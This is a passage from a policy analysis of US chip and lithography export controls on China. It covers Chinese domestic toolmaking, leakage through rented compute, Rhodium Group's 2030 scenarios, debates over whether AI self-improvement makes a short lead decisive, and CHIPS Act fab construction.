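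China may also not keep buying at that rate. Its share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025 and 14 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. ASML attributed part of the 2024 peak to delayed orders. These percentages measure the value of all ASML machines sold, so they don't give the number of immersion machines Chinese fabs bought in 2026. Still, a total of 90 looks less likely than it did a year earlier.

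The study's assumption that China could move machines to advanced lines is reasonable. Dutch licences depend on which fab is buying, and Ball (2025), testifying to Congress for the Foundation for American Innovation, said that Chinese firms stockpile the machines or divert them to advanced production once they are in the country. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that restrictions on named companies hinder those companies, but that Chinese buyers get round them by disguising who they are. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) concluded, much as Brown and Khan did, that without new limits on older machines, Huawei will be able to print enough chips to contest the American lead.

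### When China could make its own lithography machines

The ceiling would rise if Chinese firms could build the machines themselves. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. Later reports identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which has absorbed teams from several Chinese lithography start-ups. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* adds that the machines rely on foreign parts, mostly Japanese, and trail ASML's in performance and reliability.

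Even if they worked as well as ASML's, twenty-five machines by the end of 2027 would add only about 8 per cent to China's stock of capable machines. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* argues that Chinese firms are unlikely to master the technology quickly, because SMEE, the country's established lithography company, had trouble even with simpler DUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* reports that leading figures in the Chinese industry, including a co-founder of SMIC, have called their own equipment sector "small, fragmented, and weak". They were arguing for more state coordination, which gave them a motive to stress the weakness.

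Forecasts differ according to what they count as success. TrendForce (2026), a market-research firm, estimated in September that volume production of Chinese DUV machines was two to five years away. Brown does not expect machines good enough for AI chips, in numbers large enough to matter, until the 2030s. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts that point in the mid-2030s. It measures how long the world industry took between milestones, such as the thirty years from the first experimental DUV machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and applies similar intervals to China. This method could overestimate the time China needs, because China can study finished machines and hire experienced engineers, or underestimate it, because China has to replace an international network of suppliers.

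Chinese EUV machines are further off. The AI Futures Project expects them at commercial scale in the late 2030s, and TrendForce's report also describes them as unlikely within a decade. In early 2025, China completed a prototype that fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had yet to produce a working chip.

Stealing an EUV machine would save China less time in building its own than one might expect. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China, which ASML denied. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that owning a machine would not be enough to copy it. The mirrors and light source come from specialised suppliers, and engineers cannot learn how to make these parts by taking them apart.

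### How far leakage could shrink the gap

Chinese firms can get rented or smuggled chips much sooner than chips from new fabs. The remote-access rule of November 2026 was supposed to close the larger channel, renting, and its effect depends mainly on how much rented compute it stops. In a model published by ChinaTalk, each additional ten percentage points of rented compute stopped delays China's supply of compute for training frontier models by a little more than a month, measured at the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented compute would delay it by five or six months, and stopping a fifth by two or three.

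Several things could keep that share low. The exemption for recommendation systems matters because the operator of the two largest data centres for Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. BIS alone interprets the exemption and cannot easily verify what a tenant's chips are doing. Middlemen could also lease computing power in countries with less scrutiny, and a consultant quoted in the December *Economist* article named Japan and Kazakhstan.

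Enforcement is uncertain too. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk's writers doubt that it will do so consistently. Commerce did add seven Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List in late November, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation. A week later, Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, which should make smuggling harder.

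Leakage on its own would probably shrink the gap without closing it. Before the rule, SemiAnalysis expected the data-centre capacity that large Chinese companies lease abroad to double to nearly four gigawatts by 2029, while American capacity should reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The larger danger is that the United States decides to allow Chinese firms this kind of access. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS returned the applications without a decision, but approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese firms can use abroad.

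### What Washington could give away

A decision to sell could move the ratio further in a single year than any other route. The January 2026 rule lets BIS license sales to China of the H200, a chip just below Nvidia's best (IST, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The conditions are independent testing in the United States, a payment of 25 per cent to the Treasury, and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold in the United States (Esposito and Sergi, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, 2026).

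The cap still allows large sales. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, estimates that sales up to the limit would raise China's total processing power to more than three and a half times its projected 2026 level. An increase of that size would reduce the 6.5-fold gap between the national stocks to less than twofold, although IAPS made its estimate earlier and probably started from a smaller Chinese total.

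Nvidia had proposed selling China the B30A, a reduced version of its B300 chip. IFP estimates that American firms would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as Chinese firms in 2026 if the United States exported no chips to China and nobody smuggled any. With sales of the B30A, the ratio would fall below four. If other American companies sold comparable chips as well, Chinese firms could obtain slightly more than American firms. IFP favours strict controls, and the last case assumes very large sales, but selling these chips would almost certainly reduce the American lead.

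These calculations describe what Chinese firms could buy, but so far Beijing has refused to let them buy it. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. In January, Chinese customs officers were told to block the chips, and in April the US commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Some H200s are apparently in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in. Sales therefore depend on Beijing as well as Washington, and a shortage caused by the new remote-access rule gives Chinese officials a reason to reconsider.

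### Rhodium Group's scenarios to 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, combines several of these routes. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and channels Chinese demand for remote access through the large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7-fold in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5-fold, or to 3-fold if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. In the enforcement scenario, controls on remote access and smuggling are effective and H200 licences end. The gap rises from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027, and by 2030 it is 17-fold, or 5-fold if China's expansion succeeds.

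| Policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production expands |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Strict enforcement adds more to the US lead when Chinese chip production stays weak. If compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the lag formula implies that strict enforcement adds about 1.3 years when production is weak (a 17-fold compute advantage instead of 5-fold) and a little over half a year when production is strong (5-fold instead of 3-fold). Under strict enforcement, the difference between weak and strong Chinese production is also about 1.3 years.

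Washington could also fare worse than in the transactional scenario. Rhodium regards closing the unregulated channels as necessary under either policy, so continued smuggling and uncontrolled rental could push the ratio below these figures. Rhodium thinks the most likely result is a muddled path between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep the United States from committing fully to either.

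### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Rhodium assumes in its table that American policy and Chinese production are separate. Many critics of the controls disagree. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concedes that the controls have bought time but argues that they also produced a Chinese industry independent of the West. Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly urges Washington to keep China dependent on American chips.

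The argument has four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. The controls make American supply unavailable or unreliable. This is plainly true. Jordamøn points out that Washington tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again, on a schedule that no buyer could plan around.
2. Chinese buyers respond by turning to Chinese suppliers. Here the evidence is fairly good. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, and Shanghai requires state-owned data centres to obtain more than half of their chips from domestic firms.
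3. The additional sales and subsidies make Chinese chips and machines better sooner than they would otherwise have been. This is plausible but hard to measure.
4. The acceleration outweighs the delay that the controls cause. The whole objection rests on this premise, and its supporters have offered the least evidence for it.

The usual reply is that Beijing's drive predates the controls, and it concerns the third premise. Besides the 2014 policy, those who make this reply can point to the *Made in China 2025* plan, which Beijing announced in 2015 and which led to detailed targets for chip equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists these targets, including domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030.

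The controls may have affected the pace of China's chip effort even if that effort began before them. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that China's third state semiconductor fund gave priority to chip-making equipment after the controls escalated, so the controls apparently changed where the money went.

Private and state-owned Chinese fabs spent 13 billion dollars on ASML's machines in two years, while their government was urging them to buy domestic ones. They prefer the foreign machines when they can get them. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers customers they have so far lacked. @lithos_graphein (2026) expects in *Lithography War* that the proposal in Congress to stop ASML from servicing machines already in China would also speed up Chinese lithography. Without ASML's engineers, fabs would have to learn to repair and replace the parts themselves.

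If the critics are entirely right, strict enforcement would cause Chinese production to expand and a transactional policy would keep it weak. On Rhodium's figures, the gap in 2030 would then be 5-fold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still have produced a much wider gap in 2027, but China would enter the 2030s with a larger chip industry that Washington could no longer influence. The critics' objection is therefore decisive only for someone who cares more about the 2030s than about the next three years.

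A comparison across products could be the most useful evidence for separating any effect of the controls from what Beijing would have done anyway. Washington and its allies restricted EUV machines, advanced chips, etching tools and high-bandwidth memory at different times, and they left older equipment mostly unrestricted. If the controls speed up Chinese production, China's share of the market for each restricted product should rise faster after the restriction than its share for unrestricted products. The known cases are mixed. A company spun off from SMEE claims to have installed at least 500 machines of an old type that foreign firms could largely sell freely, which suggests that Chinese toolmakers make progress without a ban. But SMEE struggled with the next, more advanced types, where it also faced open foreign competition.

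Beijing's own deadlines offer a weaker test. China reportedly began producing immersion DUV machines in 2026, at least a year after its target. If the controls had greatly accelerated the work, one might have expected it to finish early, though the target may never have been realistic. Beijing's refusal of the H200s in 2026 fits both accounts, since it may always have meant to replace American chips or may have decided to because of three years of changing rules.

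A future ban on DUV sales or servicing would give the clearest evidence of whether controls speed up Chinese toolmaking. Shanghai Aishengna has published a plan to make twenty machines in 2027. If its output rose far above that after a ban, while Chinese production of unrestricted tools grew at its old rate, the critics would have a strong case that the ban caused the increase. Outsiders might still have trouble counting the machines, since unlisted companies and selective leaks have made Chinese progress harder to assess, as American Affairs observes.

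### A crisis over Taiwan

McGuire described two separate production systems for AI chips, an American one that relies largely on factories in Taiwan and a Chinese one that does not. A blockade or invasion that stopped TSMC's fabs there would therefore hurt the American side much more. American firms would keep the chips they already had, but could add only chips made elsewhere, such as at TSMC's fabs in Arizona.

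The existing American stock would protect the American lead for some time. Suppose, as an extreme case, that this stock froze at thirty million H100-equivalents, and that China started with 4.6 million and added only its own production. If that production were about half a million to a million in 2026 and doubled every year, the Chinese stock would reach the American one in 2030 or 2031.

Annual doubling would be difficult during such a crisis. SMIC and CXMT need spare parts and service from ASML, the new Chinese lithography machines need Japanese components, and the governments concerned would probably cut off both. Chinese firms would also lose access to rented chips in Southeast Asia. But American labs would suffer well before the stocks were equal, because their models improve partly through rapid growth in compute, and that growth would stop at once.

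A crisis of this kind depends on decisions in Beijing, Taipei and Washington, so its date can't be predicted from trends in chip production. The controls could slightly affect those decisions, because a stoppage at TSMC hurts China less when Chinese companies can no longer buy from it. TSMC still made chips for firms such as ByteDance and Baidu until November 2026, but the *Financial Times*, as cited by ChinaTalk, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause those shipments in response to the new rule. Chinese carmakers and electronics firms still depend on Taiwan for many other chips, so Beijing would have a lot to lose even if the pause became permanent.

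## Whether a temporary lead can become a lasting one

Strict controls could preserve an American lead of a few years in chips until China's own industry catches up, probably in the 2030s. The lead in models is only six to twelve months. The value of such a lead depends on how AI develops. If AI systems soon begin to improve themselves, the country ahead at that point might stay ahead, and even a short lead could be decisive. If AI changes economies and armies slowly, as electricity did, a lead of some months in 2027 will hardly matter by 2045. Rhodium Group associates the first view with Anthropic and many China hawks, and the second with Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, and his allies in the technology industry.

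### The argument that a short lead is decisive

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for this view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, a week after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model. He predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. If China could get those chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. Amodei feared that China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. They could use them to build better ones, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei called this a possibility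 and said it was unclear whether such a unipolar world would last.

China got millions of chips, counting rented and smuggled ones, but many companies share them, and the American stock is several times larger.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) develops the argument into two scenarios. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes in the controls and stops distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models then trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap systems abroad. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to turn into an advantage in algorithms, because labs need chips to run experiments, "and from there into a durable lead in AI itself", though it denies that the competition has a finish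 line.

The conclusion that a short window is decisive needs five premises:

1. AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up as a result.
2. The speed-up feeds on itself, so a developer that gets there first pulls further ahead.
3. Rivals cannot copy their way back.
4. The leader can turn better models into military and economic power before rivals catch up.
5. All of this happens while the window is open.

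Anthropic has a commercial stake in the argument. The controls hold back its Chinese competitors, the anti-distillation laws it wants would protect its product, and the export promotion it asks for would enlarge its market. Much of the best evidence for the first premise also comes from inside Anthropic, and outsiders have had little chance to check it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that writers use "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Some apply it to any case of today's models helping to build better ones, which is already happening. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that builds its successor without people.

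In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development its model Claude does, rating each kind of work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* had forecast that the automated workforce of each leading lab would reach tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Anthropic, at least, has reached the tens of thousands.

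Having AI do a larger share of the work doesn't translate directly into faster progress. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest one step after another at their old pace, the whole would go only 35 per cent faster (1 / 0.74 = 1.35). Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the steps that haven't sped up limit the overall gain. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has already become such a limit at Anthropic. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration.

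Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a public test that measures whether a model can reproduce published research results from the original code and data. Models went from about 20 per cent success in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, but Anthropic concedes that scores on such tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

METR tried a more direct measure, according to The Decoder. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each further one per cent took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models the optimised program and up to 10,000 dollars each to improve it, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots in an orchard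 that pick the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison is right, agents will give each lab a burst of easy gains and then slow down until better models can make the harder ones. Contributors had already found most of the easy gains in METR's test program, so the result probably understates what agents can do on a lab's newer and less optimised code.

The first premise is therefore partly true. AI does a large and fast-growing share of the work at one leading lab, but the lab judged in July that this had not yet changed the pace dramatically.

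### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when AI would keep accelerating its own progress even if labs stopped adding staff and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is how much more efficient algorithms become for a given increase in research effort, *e* is how much research effort grows when AI models gain one point on Epoch AI's index of ability, and *c* is how many points AI models gain from a given increase in algorithmic efficiency. The model puts all three on logarithmic scales, so they can be multiplied together.

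The economists set *r* at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate *c* at 6.5, so models gain 6.5 points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The condition is then *e* > 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point of ability would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. One point separates Claude Opus 4.7 from the next version, Opus 4.8.

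The paper has no direct measurement of *e*, so it estimates it from a survey. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave engineers no clear benefit. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that they were about four times as productive with Claude. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, so the estimate of *e* is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point, which is well below the threshold.

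The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4 per cent per point. But an average over 16 points hides the trend. If all of the gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent per point and we would already have passed the threshold. The economists believe that *e* is rising. Two of them wrote in July that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, and they called the calibration a first draft.

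Feedback below the threshold still amplifies gains. At 9 per cent per point, the product in the formula is about 0.56, so each gain in algorithms eventually leads to a further gain about half as large, which leads to another, and so on. A lab that permanently raised its research effort by 10 per cent would end up with algorithms about 24 per cent more efficient. An American advantage in research effort would grow in the same way if none of the gains leaked to China.

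If automated researchers have more ideas than a lab can test, the number of chips limits how fast research can go. Labs use most of their research chips for experiments, about 90 per cent at OpenAI in 2024 by one estimate the economists cite. This weakens the second premise, since the acceleration would fade unless labs kept adding chips. But a country with 6 to 16 times as much compute as its rival could test far more ideas, so Amodei's side could be wrong about an intelligence explosion and still right to value the chip lead.

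### Copying a lead and using it

Chinese labs already recover part of the American lead through distillation. IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage would give the United States a lead of about 13 months without distillation, so stopping distillation could secure the low end of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. At the same rate, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times as much compute as China has, but Rhodium's most favourable case for 2030 is 17 times. Reaching the upper half of the range would therefore also require strong feedback from using AI to speed up AI research.

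Chinese labs could also share in that feedback by using American models in their own research, which Anthropic says they do. A Chinese lab that can get Claude to write its code gains some of the same speed-up as an American lab. American labs could prevent this by keeping their strongest models in house, but they would lose the revenue that pays for their chips.

A lead of constant length also gives a larger advantage as progress accelerates. If algorithms improve twofold each year, a nine-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.7. If they improve tenfold, the factor is 5.6. But a rival that reaches the same milestones nine months later will also accelerate, and will catch up whenever the leader hits a limit. To make the lead last, the leader would have to use it to do something its rival could not later undo.

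A temporary lead turning into a lasting one is easiest to imagine in software. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, given early access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have looked for those bugs too. Anthropic says a government that controls such a model could deploy new abilities in weeks. Physical power takes much longer, because countries still have to build ships and missiles. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and to be slower in messier fields. A short lead could therefore give the United States a large advantage in cyber operations while the balance of forces around Taiwan stayed much the same and China kept its nuclear weapons.

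A rival that believed a lead in AI would be decisive might act before the other side gained it. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, warns that if Beijing thought American companies were about to reach human-level AI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. The essay also mentions cyber or physical attacks on data centres. This danger depends on what each government believes, so it could arise even if the belief in a decisive lead is mistaken.

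### The argument that spreading AI matters more

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe have argued that general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use, affect the balance of power in ways that are "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers" (quoted in a late 2024 Carnegie Endowment article). In Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain around 1900 because it trained many ordinary engineers and spread machine-building methods across its industries, while Germany made more of the famous discoveries in chemistry but gained less from them.

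Applied to the chip controls, the argument runs:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, so its effect on national power comes mainly from use throughout the economy.
2. Such use takes decades.
3. Rivals get each innovation long before that process is complete, so being first brings little.
4. Withholding the technology costs the leader markets and encourages rivals to build their own.

The first premise is plausible, and Anthropic partly agrees with it. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic treats domestic adoption and worldwide sales as separate fronts and warns that China could win on both and so make up for having weaker models.

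The evidence for slow adoption is good so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. But the decisive-lead argument concerns AI labs and intelligence agencies, which adopt AI faster than most firms. In six months, the share of their work that Anthropic's research staff let Claude lead rose from almost none to a quarter. Both camps may therefore be right about different parts of the economy.

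The third premise describes AI models better than chips. Chinese labs have matched American models within months, but Chinese firms still can't match chips that TSMC could make years ago. The Carnegie article's historical example also fits chips poorly. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery at home during the Industrial Revolution, and the article says this mostly shrank the market for British companies and gave other countries an advantage. But ASML's machines are much harder to copy than a loom, which a skilled mechanic could reproduce from memory, because they depend on suppliers that took decades to develop.

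Nvidia and its allies rely mostly on the fourth premise. Huang and others who agree with him describe self-improvement as another step in normal AI development, and they would rather keep China dependent on American chips. An opinion column in the Hindustan Times defends the past tolerance of offshore data centres on similar grounds. According to the column, these centres drew Chinese customers away from Chinese chipmakers and may have let American agencies look at the data passing through them. The column favours long-term technological leadership over making the most of a "fleeting" advantage.

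Ding's argument gives Nvidia less support than it might seem to. If power comes from using AI everywhere, China needs huge numbers of chips to run models in its factories, hospitals and government offices, and American sales would supply them. On the diffusion view, the United States should adopt AI widely and train its own people. Whether it should sell chips to China depends on whether Chinese dependence on them would give Washington leverage that it would dare to use.

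The commercial interests on this side are at least as large as Anthropic's. Nvidia would sell more chips if the rules were looser, but the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* points out that the controls may also help it by holding back Chinese competitors. Chip equipment makers at first warned of a "death spiral", but their business did very well in their first two years under the controls. Meta, which has released many of its models for anyone to download, has lobbied against controls on model weights. So have venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, which invest in companies that build on such models.

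### How timelines change the value of the controls

The decisive-lead argument also depends on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on a large scale, arriving soon. The International Center for Law & Economics regards this timing as the central question, and contrasts Amodei's forecast with the doubts of Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter *Stratechery*. If transformative AI arrives in two or three years, the controls could keep China from deploying it widely. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, and the United States would have given up revenue and encouraged Chinese independence.

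Rhodium's scenarios give rough estimates of how much strict enforcement would add to the American lead, compared with making deals with Beijing. If compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, strict enforcement adds about seven months of chip growth in 2027. By 2030 it adds between zero and about 1.3 years, depending on how much the controls themselves spur Chinese production. In fifteen years the 2026 chip rules will probably no longer hold China back, but a Chinese equipment industry that grew up because of them might still exist.

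A simple calculation shows how sure of short timelines a defender of the controls has to be. Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives while the window is open. Suppose the controls put China *a* years further behind in that case, and leave it *b* years further ahead than it would otherwise have been if AI arrives later. If a year gained counts as much as a year lost, the controls are worth having when

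*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With a delay of three years and a later loss of one year, *p* has to exceed 25 per cent. If the later loss is also three years, *p* has to exceed 50 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show that someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely before 2030 can still support the controls if the later loss is small. They also show why it matters so much whether the controls speed up Chinese industry by more than they delay it, which is the premise in the critics' case with the least evidence behind it. Someone who accepts Amodei's premises would also value a year of lead at the critical moment far more than a year lost in 2041, which lowers the required probability. But the required probability rises because three years of delay in chips has so far meant only about one year in models, even before counting distillation.

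Forecasts of *p* differ widely. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters whether the growth of effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The experts put the chance at 20 per cent and the forecasters at 8. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. These forecasts are of different events, and much happened in the nine months between them. The evidence on AI research fits a view between these positions. Progress is speeding up, but the acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining, and nobody has shown that it won't become so.

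The International Center for Law & Economics concludes that Washington should be ready to adjust the controls as evidence arrives. That is sensible because the policy's value depends on an unknown date, but each further change gives Chinese buyers another reason to turn to Huawei.

Most uses of the time have some value on either view, but their order changes:

| Use of the time | If a short lead is decisive | If spread over decades decides |
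|---|---|---|
| Factories and research at home | Data centres and power come first, since most new fabs would open too late | High priority, together with training workers and adopting AI widely |
| Selling American AI abroad | Mainly to close allies, who can keep chips and models secure | High priority, before Chinese suppliers win the customers |
| Slowing down for safety work | Valuable, because the most dangerous systems are near, but it spends the lead | Less urgent, since there is more time to learn from experience |
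| Defences against misuse | Urgent, before rival models have the same abilities | Useful, at a steadier pace |
| Bargaining with Beijing | Best done while the lead is largest, without selling top chips | Chip sales can be part of the bargain |

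## Building factories and funding research at home

Keeping a lead in chips depends on continued production, for which the United States relies on Taiwan. TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips and still makes almost all of its newest generation, the 2-nanometre chips, in Taiwan, according to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026). Many defenders of the controls therefore want Washington to use the time to build factories and fund research. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, lists the chance to expand allied supply among the main benefits of the delay. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) grants that the controls may buy time, but only for a country that uses it to build.

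The controls slow Chinese chipmaking, but they don't secure American firms' supply of chips, which a war or blockade around Taiwan could stop. They also become less effective as Chinese firms learn to make their own chipmaking machines. A chip factory that opens in 2030 would still be running after the controls have weakened, so building factories at home could turn a temporary advantage into a longer one.

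The United States would want fabs at home whether or not it held China back, but the delay makes them easier to keep in business. Chinese capacity in older types of chip grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the global total, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. A new American fab with high costs would struggle if Chinese capacity in advanced chips grew the same way. The controls postpone that growth, which gives fabs that open before it time to cut their costs and sign up customers.

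### How a fab goes up

A fab takes years to build because most of the work has to happen in order. Builders first pour a foundation stiff enough to keep passing trucks from shaking the machines. They then build a cleanroom on it, where fans constantly push filtered air through the ceiling, and plants beside it to supply very pure water and gases. Engineers then bring in more than a thousand machines. An EUV machine arrives in dozens of freight containers, and its maker's technicians need months to assemble and adjust it.

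After that, engineers have to learn to run the fab well. A wafer takes about three months to go through its many hundreds of steps, so they may find out in June that they set a machine badly in March. They run many batches in parallel to learn faster, but they can't shorten the three months. Yield rises slowly as they find the faults, and customers test sample chips for months before they place large orders.

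American fabs have also become slower to build. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2021 that the time between starting construction and starting production had risen from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s. Permits explain part of the increase, and in 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised chip projects from federal environmental review.

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is a more recent example. The company announced its first fab there in May 2020, began building in 2021 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction began. It started building the second fab in late 2022. Tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC said the building was complete and it was installing machines. The company aimed for volume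 production in the third quarter of 2027, which would be nearly five years after construction began.

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, and its announcement gave no production date, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes. The fab will reach volume production in mid-2030 if it takes as long as the first Arizona fab, or in the second half of 2031 if it takes as long as the second.

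Either date is far too late to affect a lead in models of six to twelve months, but it fits the window in compute better. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, the United States still has between three and 17 times as much compute as China, and most forecasts put Chinese parity in chipmaking well into the 2030s. A fab started now could therefore open before China catches up, though not long before if the controls weaken. One started in 2029 probably would not open until 2033 or 2034. To open within the window, fabs have to be started several years before it closes.

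### What the CHIPS Act paid for

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 is the main American law on the subject. According to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, it appropriated over 52 billion dollars. Of that, 39 billion went to grants and loans for factories and 11 billion to research run by the Commerce Department, with smaller sums for defence, training and work with allies. The Act also created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of what a company spends on a chip factory and its machines.

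By early 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded most of the money for factories, including up to 7.9 billion dollars to Intel, about 6.2 billion to Micron and 4.7 billion to Samsung. TSMC received up to 6.6 billion in grants and access to up to 5 billion in loans for three fabs, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The grant was about a tenth of the 65 billion dollars that TSMC then planned to spend.

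For a company that keeps building, the tax credit is worth much more than the grants. In July 2025 Congress raised it to 35 per cent, so a fab that costs 25 billion dollars could earn its owner up to 8.75 billion. But a company qualifies only if it begins construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab less than four weeks before the deadline. Unless Congress moves the date, plants begun in 2027 or later will get no credit, in the years when the delay to China should be worth the most.

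The Trump administration kept the law but changed its terms. In August 2025 it turned 8.9 billion dollars of Intel's grants, most of them still unpaid, into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. It also dropped the construction milestones that Intel had to meet to receive the money. Taxpayers can now gain if Intel recovers, but Washington has less power to make the company finish a particular fab.

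China has spent more, though estimates of how much more differ widely. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* puts Chinese state support at 142 billion dollars from 2014 to 2023, more than three times the American figure. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* quotes the historian Chris Miller as suggesting that China probably invested the equivalent of the whole CHIPS Act "virtually every year since 2014". That would be around 500 billion dollars over the same ten years. Miller's estimate includes spending by provinces and cities, which often take shares in chip firms instead of giving subsidies, and this may explain much of the difference.

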